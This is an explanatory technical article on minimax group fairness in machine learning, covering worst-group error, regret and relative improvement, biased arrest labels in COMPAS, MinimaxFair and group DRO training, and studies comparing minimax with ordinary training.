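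When base rates differ, which group is worst off can depend on the measure. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, with 200 sick people in A and 100 in B. If the hospital finds half of the sick people in each group, the true positive rates (TPRs) are equal, but B is worst off by the number found, with 50 people to A's 100. If the hospital moved appointments from A to B until it found 70 sick people in each group, the numbers found would be equal, but A would be worst off by TPR, with 35% to B's 70%.

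The TPR seems the better choice for specialist appointments, because healthy people rarely need them. The count is easier to defend for a school programme for gifted children. A neighbourhood may have fewer children who qualify because its schools are worse, and using the TPR would then give it fewer places.

Even when base rates are equal, a worst-group rule can waste scarce appointments if the hospital knows much less about one group. Suppose the hospital has 100 appointments for two groups of equal size. Of the people it would pick from group A, 80% are sick, but in group B, where medical records are poor, only 20% are. For simplicity, assume these percentages stay the same however many people it picks.

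| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Sick people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find as many as possible | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Max-min (same number found in each group) | 20 | 80 | 32 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without a fairness rule, B gets nothing. The max-min rule, which is minimax fairness for a quantity where more is better, gives B most of the places because fewer of the people picked there are sick. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that whenever the model can identify more high-risk people in one group, the max-min rule gives the other group at least as large a share of places. Equal opportunity does the same when the groups have equal base rates. If only 2% of the people picked in B were sick, the max-min rule would give B about 98 places and find only 4 sick people in total.

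Bachmat and Livni Navon adapt a rule called proportional fairness from research on sharing resources. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' counts, weighted by group size. Doubling a small count is worth as much as doubling a large one. They prove that, for two groups of equal size and a model with accurate probabilities, the rule finds at least half as many people as the hospital could with no fairness rule. In the 2% case, it would find 41 people.

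Their other proposal, "achievable equal opportunity", divides the number of sick people found in each group by the number that the hospital would find if it gave that group every place. Sick people whom the hospital could not have identified therefore no longer count against it. In this example, the maximums are 80 for A and 20 for B, and an even split of places achieves half of each. With m groups, the hospital finds at least 1/m as many sick people under this rule as it could without any restriction.

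### When one group is harder to predict

The same idea leads to an objection to minimax fairness in general. The group with the highest error may be the hardest to predict, and judging models only by that group's error can permit large, avoidable errors in other groups. Suppose the lowest error any available classifier can achieve is 5% for group A and 30% for group B, and an institution is choosing between models V and W.

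| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Error, group A | 20% | 6% |
| Error, group B | 30% | 31% |
| Highest error | 30% | 31% |
| Gap | 10 points | 25 points |
| Regret, group A | 15 points | 1 point |
| Regret, group B | 0 points | 1 point |
| Highest regret | 15 points | 1 point |

V scores better than W on both minimax fairness and the gap. With 1,000 people in each group, V makes 140 more errors than W in group A and only 10 fewer in group B. V's error rate is as low as possible for B but four times what it needs to be for A. Minimax fairness doesn't count this against V because it uses only the highest group error rate, which is B's, and the gap narrows as A's error rate rises towards B's.

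Regret is a group's error minus the lowest error achievable for that group. Minimax regret chooses the classifier whose highest regret is lowest:

h* = argmin over h of ( max over k of [ error_k(h) − lowest achievable error_k ] )

This rule favours W, which is within a point of the best possible result for both groups. To use it, an institution has to estimate the lowest achievable error for each group, usually by training a separate model on that group. These estimates may also be inaccurate, especially for small groups.

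Regret can also be hard to minimise on new data. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) compared regret across age groups for a method that compresses data into fewer variables. Minimising the highest regret alone gave the best results on the training data. But an objective that also counted average error typically reduced the highest regret more on new data.

### Measuring each group's share of the possible improvement

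Regret treats a point of error as equally important in every group, which can be unfair to a group with little to gain. Han and colleagues propose dividing the improvement that a group gets by the improvement that it could have had:

relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the average income for everyone. A score of 100% means the model is as good as possible for the group, and a negative score means it is worse than the baseline. Maximin relative improvement chooses the model whose lowest group score is highest.

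Han and colleagues tried both rules on census data from North Dakota, predicting workers' incomes from their ages. Age was about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as white workers' incomes. Minimax regret gave relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers, so the baseline would have served white workers better. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups a relative improvement of 57%.

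If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, minimax regret leaves the two groups almost equally far from their best results, at 1.74 and 1.8 units short. Under maximin relative improvement, the shortfalls are 0.43 and 4.3. Switching from minimax regret to relative improvement therefore improves the result for white workers by about 1.3 units and worsens it for non-white workers by about 2.5. Someone who cares about the size of errors may prefer minimax regret for this reason, even though its percentages look lopsided. However, relative improvement guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, if the baseline is one of the available models.

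The choice of baseline can change which model ranks higher. Suppose the baseline's error is 50% for group A and 35% for group B. Model V's relative improvements are then 67% for A and 100% for B, and model W's are 98% and 80%. W ranks higher because its smaller improvement is 80%, compared with V's 67%. If the baseline's error for B were 32% instead, W's relative improvement for B would fall to 50%, and V would rank higher.

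Differences in predictability are common, at least for simple models. Han and colleagues compared the possible improvement for two groups in 400 cases, covering all 50 US states, two ways of dividing workers (by race or by sex) and four features used one at a time. One group had more than twice as much to gain as the other in 26% of cases, and the two were roughly equal in only 27%. Models that combine many features may show smaller or larger differences. Han and colleagues recommend relative improvement as the criterion mainly for cases where groups differ greatly in predictability.

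### When the features or labels are themselves unfair

Using regret or relative improvement means taking each group's lowest achievable error as given. But group B's 30% may result from earlier decisions, such as choosing features that suit A or keeping worse records for B. Model W's regret of 1 point would then make it look almost perfect even though it misclassified nearly a third of B's members.

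Changing what counts as achievable can reverse the ranking. If an extra blood test would bring the lowest achievable error for B down to 15%, V's highest regret would still be 15 points, but W's would rise from 1 point to 16. V would then be slightly better by this measure, though both would be far from what the hospital could achieve by paying for the test. An institution that uses regret should therefore report it alongside each group's actual error, and explain why it can't lower the best achievable error with better data.

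Biased labels are harder to detect, because they affect every measure that uses them. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but the records show only arrests. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. If police miss more white reoffenders, some white defendants counted as false positives, and some counted as true negatives, did reoffend.

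Fogliato and colleagues worked out how far this could change the comparison. For simplicity, they assumed that the records were right for Black defendants and that nobody was arrested for a crime they had not committed. They then asked what would follow if both groups had reoffended at the same rate, which requires about 12% of white defendants to be reoffenders whom the police never caught. The result depends on how many of these people COMPAS had flagged. Applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts gives the two extremes:

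| Measure | Black defendants | White, as recorded | White, if COMPAS flagged all the uncaught | White, if it flagged none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% | 60% |
| All predictions that were wrong | 36% | 33% | 21% | 45% |
| Did not reoffend, among people flagged | 37% | 41% | 6% | 41% |

Under these assumptions, Black defendants still have the higher FPR and white defendants the higher false-negative rate, whichever extreme is closer to the truth. Fogliato and colleagues found that these gaps would usually be larger than the recorded ones. The other two comparisons are less certain. Either group could have the higher share of wrong predictions. If just 33 of the 349 white defendants recorded as false positives had reoffended without an arrest, white defendants would no longer be worse off by the last measure.

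No choice between minimax error, regret and relative improvement corrects for arrest data that reflect where police patrolled. A model that predicted those arrests perfectly would have zero error and zero regret for both groups. It may help for a court to judge the model by violent reoffending alone, since Fogliato and colleagues note that the limited evidence suggests unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. But ProPublica found only 652 violent reoffenders among the 4,020 defendants in its analysis of violent reoffending, and only 20% of the people whom COMPAS expected to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

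## How is a classifier trained to do best for its worst-off group?

Once an institution has chosen which error to count, it needs to find the classifier whose highest group error is lowest. Ordinary training software can't do this directly because it minimises an average over everyone in the data. But most of it accepts weights, which make some people's errors count more than others'. Most minimax training searches for the weights that make the highest group error as low as possible. If a bank gives group B's applicants more weight, for example, the software fits a model that makes fewer mistakes on B and usually more on A.

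### A game between a learner and a regulator

Diana and colleagues treat the search as a game between two parts of one algorithm. The "regulator" sets a weight for each group, and the "learner" fits the model with the lowest weighted error. The learner tries to make that error small and the regulator tries to make it large:

min over h of ( max over λ of ( λ_1 × error_1(h) + … + λ_K × error_K(h) ) )

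The weights λ are never negative and add up to one. For a given model, the regulator gets the largest total by putting all the weight on the group with the highest error, so the inner maximum is the highest group error. Solving the game therefore solves the minimax problem.

A regulator that always put all its weight on the worst-off group would make the learner ignore everyone else, and the models would lurch from favouring one group to favouring another. Diana and colleagues' algorithm, MinimaxFair, changes the weights gradually:

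1. Each group's starting weight is its share of the data, so the first model is the one that ordinary training would produce.
2. The learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error, its "best response" to the current weights.
3. The regulator measures each group's error under that model and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × error). The learning rate η sets how fast the weights move.
4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.
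5. The output is a uniform mixture of all T models, which uses each one with probability 1/T.

When η is 0.1, a group with an error of 30% has its weight multiplied by about 1.03, and a group with an error of 10% by about 1.01. These factors compound over the rounds, so a group's weight depends on its errors in every round so far.

MinimaxFair needs to know people's groups only during training. A bank could instead train a separate model for each group, but it would then have to use group membership in each decision, which is illegal in some areas of credit and insurance. Separate models also don't work for overlapping groups, which MinimaxFair can handle.

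Diana and colleagues prove that, with K groups, T = ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the mixture's highest group error within ε of the lowest possible value.

1. Some mixture gives every group an error of at most v, so its weighted error is at most v whatever the weights. The learner's best response does at least as well, so its weighted error is never above v.
2. The exponential update has a known property. Averaged over T rounds, the weighted error is at most √(ln K / 2T) below the average error of whichever group did worst over those rounds.
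3. That group's average error is the mixture's highest group error, so the mixture's highest group error is at most v + √(ln K / 2T). Setting the last term equal to ε gives the formula for T.

For four groups and an ε of 0.01, or one percentage point, T is 1.386 / 0.0002, or about 6,900 rounds. Twenty groups would need about 15,000. Greater precision increases the number of rounds more than extra groups do. With four groups, getting within five points takes about 280 rounds, and getting within half a point takes about 27,700. These are upper limits, and a real run may need fewer. But every round trains a complete model, which takes little computation for a regression on a few thousand records and is impractical for a large neural network.

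### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose a bank has two groups of equal size and only two models to choose from.

| | Error, group A | Error, group B | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model h1 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Model h2 | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| h1 with probability 0.2, h2 with probability 0.8 | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Group A's error under the mixture is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 25% = 22%, and group B's is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%. The mixture's worst-group error is therefore 22%, compared with 30% and 25% for the two models used alone.

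No other mixture of the two models can bring the highest group error below 22%. If the regulator gives A a weight of 0.4 and B a weight of 0.6, both models have a weighted error of 22%, and so does every mixture of them. The highest group error is always at least as large as this weighted average.

MinimaxFair reaches this mixture without anyone calculating it. Suppose η stays at 0.1. With equal weights, h1 has a weighted error of 20% and h2 has 22.5%, so the learner picks h1. Each round with h1 raises B's weight relative to A's by about 2%. After 21 rounds, B's weight is more than 1.5 times A's, and h2 becomes the best response. Each round with h2 lowers B's relative weight by about 0.5%, so it takes four rounds with h2 to undo one with h1. The learner therefore settles into using h1 in one round out of five.

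The long opening run of h1 affects the mixture for many rounds. After 100 rounds, the mixture still uses h1 37% of the time and has a highest group error of 23.7%. After 1,000 rounds, these figures fall to 21.7% and 22.2%. The learner never settles on one model, so the algorithm outputs a mixture instead of the last model it trained.

### Deciding about people with a random mixture

If the bank picks a model at random for each applicant, each group's error averages 22%. But two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and so can one person who applies twice. The bank can't fully explain a refusal from the applicant's file, because the other model might have approved the same file.

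If the bank drew one model at random and used it for everybody, it would lose the benefit of mixing. It would have an 80% chance of drawing h2, which gets 25% of group A wrong, and a 20% chance of drawing h1, which gets 30% of group B wrong, so choosing h2 without a draw would be safer.

Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, show how large this loss can be. With ten groups and ten models, for example, each model might be wrong about everyone in a different group and right about everyone else. A uniform mixture of the models would then have an error of 10% in every group, but any single model would have an error of 100% in one group.

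One way to turn a mixture into a fixed classifier without losing its guarantee is to draw a model once for each possible set of features and keep its answer, so that people with identical features always get the same decision. The randomness of the draws averages out over many different sets of features, unless a few sets are so common that they dominate a group. Larsen and colleagues' algorithm builds on this idea, and they prove that it works if people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label regardless of group.

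That condition can fail. In the earlier example of a lender that looks at changes of address, frequent moves are a good sign among high earners and a bad one among low earners. If a model is given the moves but not the incomes, the same features would mean different things for the two groups. Larsen and colleagues prove that finding a good fixed classifier is then computationally hard in general, even if ordinary training over the same models is easy. Their result applies as the number of groups, the flexibility of the models and the required precision all grow, so it doesn't rule out a solution for two or three groups.

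### Setting a cap and moving it

Diana and colleagues use a second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, to minimise overall error while keeping every group's error at or below the cap, γ, described earlier.

The learner now gives each group a weight of p_k + λ_k, where p_k is the group's share of the data and λ_k is an extra weight that starts at zero. After each round, the regulator adds η × (error_k − γ) to the extra weight but never lets it fall below zero. A group gains weight when its error exceeds the cap γ, and loses extra weight when its error is below the cap, until only p_k is left. To cap the FPR instead, the regulator applies the extra weights only to people whose true label is negative.

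Varying the cap on group error shows how much overall accuracy is lost by meeting a stricter standard. The caps worth trying range from the highest group error under MinimaxFair (22% in the bank's case) to the highest group error under ordinary training (30%).

| Cap | Probability of h1 | Error, group A | Error, group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 17.5% | 25% | 21.25% |
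| 22% | 0.2 | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Lowering the cap from 30% to 22% reduces overall accuracy by 2 points. Accuracy rises by 8 points for group B and falls by 12 for group A. With only two models, each one-point reduction in the cap lowers overall accuracy by the same amount. On real data, Diana and colleagues found that the loss per point usually grows as the cap approaches its minimum, so a slightly looser cap can recover much of the lost accuracy.

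The relaxed algorithm has a much weaker guarantee. For the overall error and every cap to be within ε of their targets, the proof requires

T = (1 / 4ε²) × (1/ε² + 2K)²

For four groups and an ε of 0.01, that is about 250 billion rounds. So the formula shows that the algorithm converges but is no use for deciding when to stop. For that, a developer has to check whether the group errors have stopped changing.

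### Other ways to search

Martinez and colleagues look for a single set of weights that gives a good model, so the institution doesn't need a mixture of models. Their algorithm, APStar, also alternates between training and reweighting. After training each model, it lists the groups whose error is at least as high as the lowest worst-group error found so far. It then moves the weights part of the way towards an equal split among those groups. The moves get smaller over time, for example half of the way, then a third, then a quarter. When a model beats the best so far, APStar saves it and can return to larger moves. In tests on synthetic data, APStar needed fewer rounds than a method with exponential updates, but Martinez and colleagues had no proof that it always converges.

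Group DRO makes minimax training practical for neural networks. Instead of training a complete model in every round, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, update the network and the group weights together, one small batch of data at a time. They also adjust for group size, because small groups tend to lose more accuracy on new data. In their bird photographs, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group and by 1 point for the largest. Before picking the worst-off group, the adjusted method adds C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. The amount added for a group of 100 is therefore ten times the amount added for a group of 10,000.

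Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, present an algorithm that uses no group weights. At each step, it finds the group with the highest loss under the current model, draws one person from that group and adjusts the model slightly to fit that person better. At the end, it averages the model's parameters over all the steps into a single model. The method is easy to add to existing training code, but it needs a separate comparison set to measure the groups' losses.

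For convex losses, which the next part explains, the distance from the minimax optimum after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many steps. Abernethy and colleagues also give an accelerated version that reweights the whole dataset at each step. With this version, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so ten times the precision takes only ten times as many steps, although each step takes more computation.

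They also propose a remedy for the problem of a group that is hard to predict under any model. Instead of each group's own error, the algorithm can use a blend:

blended error = (1 − p) × group's error + p × overall error

For example, model V from the previous section had errors of 20% and 30%, and model W had 6% and 31%. The plain minimax rule selects V. With p at 0.2 and groups of equal size, the highest blended error is 29% for V and 28.5% for W, so the blended rule selects W. The developer has to choose p, which sets how much the overall error counts.

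Another way to avoid relying on a single group is to average the errors of the few worst-off groups, as Williamson and Menon proposed in *Fairness Risk Measures* (2019). Of the earlier classifiers, P has errors of 10%, 25% and 30%, and Q has errors of 18%, 20% and 32%. Minimax fairness favours P, but averaging over the two worst-off groups favours Q, because the average is 26% for Q and 27.5% for P. In the game, averaging over two groups is equivalent to letting the regulator put at most half of its weight on any one group. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) combines such an average with the ordinary mean over all groups.

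### Why the guarantees need a convex loss

The guarantee for MinimaxFair assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. The learner can do this when the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of a blend of two models is never higher than the same blend of their losses. Training then can't get stuck at a model that beats similar models but isn't the best overall. Linear regression with squared error and logistic regression with log loss are both convex. Log loss penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the true label.

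Convexity can also remove the need for random decisions. Suppose an applicant will repay a loan, and two models put the chance of that at 90% and 50%. Their log losses are 0.11 and 0.69, so choosing between them by coin flip gives an average loss of 0.40. Averaging their predictions gives 70%, which has a log loss of only 0.36. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) uses this to combine all the models from the game into one fixed model with the same guarantee. The method works even for neural networks, because log loss is convex in a network's predictions, though not in its parameters. However, the bank must store and run every network in the combination.

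Averaging doesn't work for yes/no decisions. If h1 has a fifth of the votes and h2 has the rest, h2 wins every disagreement, so the vote always matches h2 and group A's error goes back to 25%.

The share of wrong decisions isn't a convex loss. A tiny change to a model's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the training software can't compute which direction would reduce the errors. As a heuristic, Diana and colleagues train on log loss and report the share of wrong decisions, so the guarantee covers only log loss.

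Log loss and error rate can identify different groups as worst off. Suppose a model is 99% confident in every decision about group A and wrong in 10% of them. In group B, it is wrong in 20% of decisions, but it is 80% confident when right and only 60% confident when wrong. The average log loss is 0.47 for A and 0.36 for B, so the regulator would raise A's weight even though B's error rate is twice as high. Such mismatches may be mild in practice. On a Portuguese bank's marketing data, with customers grouped by job, Diana and colleagues found that the trade-off curve had a similar shape under both measures.

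A learner that weights the groups can also miss a good model when blends of the available models aren't themselves available. Suppose the bank had a third model with errors of 23% in group A and 23.5% in group B. If the bank can't mix models, this is the best choice, because its highest error is 23.5%, compared with 30% for h1 and 25% for h2. But the learner would never pick it, because for any weights, either h1 or h2 has a weighted error of at most 22%, and the third model's is always at least 23%. APStar has the same limitation, as Martinez and colleagues acknowledge for non-convex cases.

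A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so nobody can be sure that training has found the best response. An approximate one can be enough. Chen, Lucier and colleagues show that if training gets within 10% of the lowest possible weighted loss in every round, the mixture's highest group loss is within 10% of the minimax value, plus a term that shrinks as the rounds continue. But a developer has no general way to check whether a network is that close.

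Methods that train one network throughout have weaker guarantees. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) proves that its version of group DRO reaches an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the network no longer help much, but a very different network might still serve the worst-off group better.

The other problem, which gap penalties also had with images, is that a large network makes almost no training errors in any group, so the regulator has almost no errors to respond to. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA photographs, with groups defined by hair colour and sex. With both ordinary training and group DRO, accuracy in the worst-off group was about 100% on the training images and 41.1% on new ones. Group DRO has an effect only if the developer stops the network from fitting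 the training data so closely, by penalising large parameters more heavily or by stopping training early.

### Recent advances in solving the game

In the example worked by hand, the learner kept switching between h1 and h2. Methods that adjust the model and the weights in small steps can similarly circle the solution, so most guarantees apply only to an average over all the steps. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, prove that in the convex case the latest model can itself converge, so a developer can keep it and discard the earlier ones.

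The method takes a trial step for both players, works out which direction each should move from there, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step in those directions. This approach, known as the extragradient method, dates from 1976, but most earlier versions with a guarantee for the latest model needed a step size based on a property of the problem that is hard to estimate. The new algorithms set the step size from how quickly the directions have been changing.

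Shen and Kılınç-Karzan tested all three versions on minimax fairness with synthetic data, using 10 groups and then 20, with 200 people in each. Each version came within one millionth of satisfying the conditions for a solution after roughly 10,000 steps, which took between 4 and 10 seconds. Only one of the existing methods they tried avoided numerical overflow, and it didn't reach that precision in a practical time. For simple models with a convex loss, then, solving the game now takes little computation and doesn't have to end in a mixture.

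*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) uses a related two-step method to get the faster 1/T rate for a form of group DRO with log loss.

Other recent work combines minimax training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. Private training usually does this by clipping, which caps each record's influence on an update, and by adding random noise. Minimax training conflicts with this because it gives extra influence to people in the worst-off group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adjusts both the sampling and the clipping during training. In its experiments, accuracy for the worst-off group was higher than under the private methods tested for comparison, without a loss in overall accuracy.

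## Does minimax training beat ordinary training?

Minimax training usually takes more computation and tuning than ordinary training, and with flexible models it often does no better for the worst-off group. Researchers saw this in experiments before anyone had explained it mathematically. Minimax training helps mainly when the model is simple, when the groups are defined partly by the label being predicted, or when some feature in the data leads to wrong predictions for a minority.

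### Early comparisons

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, including Adult and German credit, each divided into four groups by two attributes such as race and sex. They trained more than 340,000 versions with different settings, so that no method would do worse only because of poor tuning. Models that combine many decision trees, such as XGBoost and random forests, matched or beat group DRO and the other specialised methods on worst-group accuracy, even though their training ignores groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO both overall and for the worst-off group. XGBoost was also much faster to train. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day of CPU time, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 days of GPU time.

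The trees may have won because they were better models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training goal. Group DRO and similar methods need a model whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters, so Gardner and colleagues ran them only on neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on tabular data.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training and group DRO more closely in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, using neural networks for both. They used the records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days, and used two intensive-care databases to predict deaths. They defined groups by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity. Besides five versions of group DRO, they tried training a separate model for each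 group, drawing equal numbers of patients from each group, and choosing the model with the best worst-group score.

With few exceptions, none of these methods improved on ordinary training for any group. For example, the ordinary model predicted deaths among the Stanford patients with an AUC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. Choosing the model by its worst group's AUC raised the women's AUC by 0.007 but gave the men no clear improvement. Pfohl and colleagues caution that they mostly tested flexible models on large datasets, so they may have missed benefits for simpler models or smaller samples.

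In *MEDFAIR* (2022), Zong, Yang and Hospedales found the same pattern in medical images. They trained over 7,000 models on ten datasets, ranging from chest X-rays to brain scans, and compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including group DRO. No alternative was significantly better, whether the test images came from the same source as the training images or a different one. This doesn't prove the methods are equally good, since a real but small difference can fail to reach significance, and four of the datasets had fewer than 500 images or scans.

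### Why ordinary training can already be minimax

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, proved that ordinary training gives every group the lowest loss it could get from any available model if two conditions hold:

1. The features reveal which group each person belongs to, and the model class includes a function that can work it out. If group membership is itself a feature, the features reveal it automatically.
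2. The model class can combine separate predictors. If it contains one model that suits group A and another that suits group B, it also contains a model that uses the first for people in A and the second for people in B.

With two groups, the combined model is

combined(x) = a(x) × f_A(x) + (1 − a(x)) × f_B(x)

where a(x) is 1 for people in group A and 0 for everyone else. A deep enough decision tree can do this by asking about group membership first and then using different rules on each branch. Logistic regression can't, because it gives each feature the same weight for everybody. In the earlier lending example, it could not treat frequent moves differently for high and low earners unless someone added a feature that combined moves with income.

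The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ordinary training produces a model that misclassifies 10% of the 1,000 people in group A and 30% of the 500 people in group B, for a total of 250 errors. Suppose also that another model in the class misclassifies only 24% of group B.

1. Take the first model's predictions for A and the second model's for B. The two conditions ensure that this combination is in the model class.
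2. The combination makes 100 errors in A and 120 in B, or 220 in total.
3. Ordinary training chooses the model with the fewest errors overall, so it would not have chosen one with 250. The better model for B therefore can't exist.

The same argument holds for any group and any loss that training averages over people. It also holds however small group B is, because even one avoidable error there would keep the total above its minimum.

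If ordinary training already gives every group its lowest achievable loss, no other model in the class can have a smaller maximum group loss. The ordinary model is also Pareto-optimal and lexicographically fair, with zero regret for every group. In the earlier example, ordinary training would find a model with errors of 5% and 30%, so there would be no need to choose between model V, which had the lower maximum error, and model W, which had the lower maximum regret.

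When groups overlap, Singh and colleagues suggest treating each combination, such as Asian men or Black women, as a separate group. They also cover the case where the features identify only part of a group. Suppose a bank leaves race out of its data, but a rule based on the other features can pick out 70% of group B and no one else. If the model class is expressive enough, ordinary training does as well for those people as training only on B. The result gives no guarantee for the other 30%.

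Ordinary training can also be minimax without identifying groups. If group membership adds no information about the label beyond what the features contain, the best prediction for a given set of features is the same in every group. A model that always makes the best prediction therefore serves every group as well as possible.

The theorem applies to the training data, so a small group may still fare badly on new data. It is also hard to check whether a particular model class meets the theorem's second condition.

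### Training the same models both ways

Singh and colleagues then tested the theorem on 36 tabular datasets, built from 11 sources by varying the task, the state or the way of grouping people. The smallest dataset covered 299 heart patients, and the largest covered 378,817 Californians from census data. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, they trained each kind of model with both ordinary and minimax training, using Diana and colleagues' algorithm for the minimax version. They included group membership as a feature, so the first condition held.

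Two statistical tests compared accuracy in the worst-off group under ordinary and minimax training. The first checked whether ordinary training was at most one percentage point worse, and the second checked whether the two were within one point of each other in either direction. In each test, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the difference is within the limit. The table gives the results on new data.

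| Model | p-value, ordinary at most 1 point worse | p-value, within 1 point either way |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0004 | 0.37 |
| Linear support vector machine | under 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Decision tree, up to 8 levels | under 0.0001 | 0.47 |
| Random forest | under 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| Neural network | under 0.0001 | 0.92 |

For all five kinds of model, then, any accuracy the worst-off group lost under ordinary training averaged less than a point. But the tests don't show that the two methods were equally good, because the p-values for support vector machines and neural networks imply that ordinary training was more than a point better on average.

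Part of that advantage came from minimax training not working properly. On the training data, the neural networks trained for minimax had a higher worst-group log loss than the ordinary ones. Minimax training therefore can't have found its optimum, because it could have chosen the ordinary network. Diana and colleagues' algorithm has no guarantee for neural networks, and Singh and colleagues ran it on them for only 200 rounds, versus up to 10,000 for the other models. The result still matters in practice because a developer would face the same difficulty, but it is weak evidence of how good a true minimax network would be.

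Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison without group membership as a feature, on 33 datasets (23 for neural networks). Ordinary training was again at most a point worse than minimax training on new data for all four kinds of model they tested.

### Simple models and groups defined by the label

Minimax training helps more when the model is too simple to treat the groups differently. Singh and colleagues found that it lowered the worst-off group's log loss under logistic regression by more than 0.01 on average, on both training and new data. For two-level decision trees, they could not rule out a gain of more than one percentage point in the worst-off group's accuracy (p = 0.14), but they could for trees with four or eight levels. These benefits are small, and for logistic regression the lower log loss did not clearly improve accuracy.

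The benefits can be much larger when the label helps define the groups, for example when a bank compares women who would repay with women who would default. The theorem doesn't apply here because the bank can't fully determine an applicant's group from the features. If it could, it would already know who would repay.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files and 300 of them would repay. A model trained the ordinary way refuses all 1,000, which makes only 300 errors but misclassifies everyone who would repay. If the bank instead approved half the applicants at random, the error rate would be 50% both for those who would repay and for those who would default. The highest group error rate would fall from 100% to 50%, but total errors would rise from 300 to 500.

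Singh and colleagues point out that Martinez and colleagues' own 2020 results fit this explanation. The minimax method in that study gave results similar to ordinary training, even with linear classifiers, except on datasets where Martinez and colleagues had used the labels to form the groups.

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, measured the difference between minimax and ordinary training on the Adult census data. The model predicted who had a high income, and the four groups were high-income men, high-income women, lower-income men and lower-income women. Accuracy in a high-income group is its true positive rate (TPR), and accuracy in a lower-income group is one minus its false positive rate (FPR). So an institution that judges its model by the lowest TPR is using groups defined partly by the label, even if it thinks of them only as men and women.

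All three methods in the table used XGBoost, and the results are for new data.

| Method | Lowest accuracy in any of the four groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary training, then a separate cut-off score for each sex | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Minimax training raised the lowest group accuracy by 18 points. Changing the cut-off scores after ordinary training raised it by 21 points and lost less overall accuracy, so even here the institution didn't need to train the model differently. However, using these cut-offs requires the institution to know or estimate each person's sex when it makes a decision, which may be legally or ethically unacceptable.

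Delaney and colleagues also used cut-offs with CelebA photographs. For 14 attributes, such as glasses or a hat, they chose one set of cut-offs to narrow the TPR gap between the sexes and another to raise the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The TPR gap was similar with both sets, at 3.2 and 3.5 points, but the choice of target had a large effect on the lowest group accuracy. It was 72.3% with the first set and 85.8% with the second, compared with 64.1% under ordinary training. Overall accuracy was 92.8% and 90.9%, respectively, with the two sets.

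### Features that mislead for a minority

Minimax training beats ordinary training by the widest margin on benchmarks where a shortcut works for most of the data but fails for a few groups. In one of these, Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so a network can do well by using the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In another benchmark, based on the CelebA dataset, the model must recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

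Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) compare several methods on these benchmarks in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. The scores below come from earlier papers, except those for their own method, the neural classification tree. Each cell gives the lowest group accuracy, then the average accuracy.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
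| Ordinary training | nowhere | 63.3% / 97.3% | 40.3% / 95.7% |
| Group DRO | training and validation data | 90.7% / 92.7% | 89.3% / 92.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | validation data | 92.1% / 96.7% | 86.9% / 91.1% |
| ExMap | nowhere | 92.5% / 96.0% | 84.4% / 91.8% |
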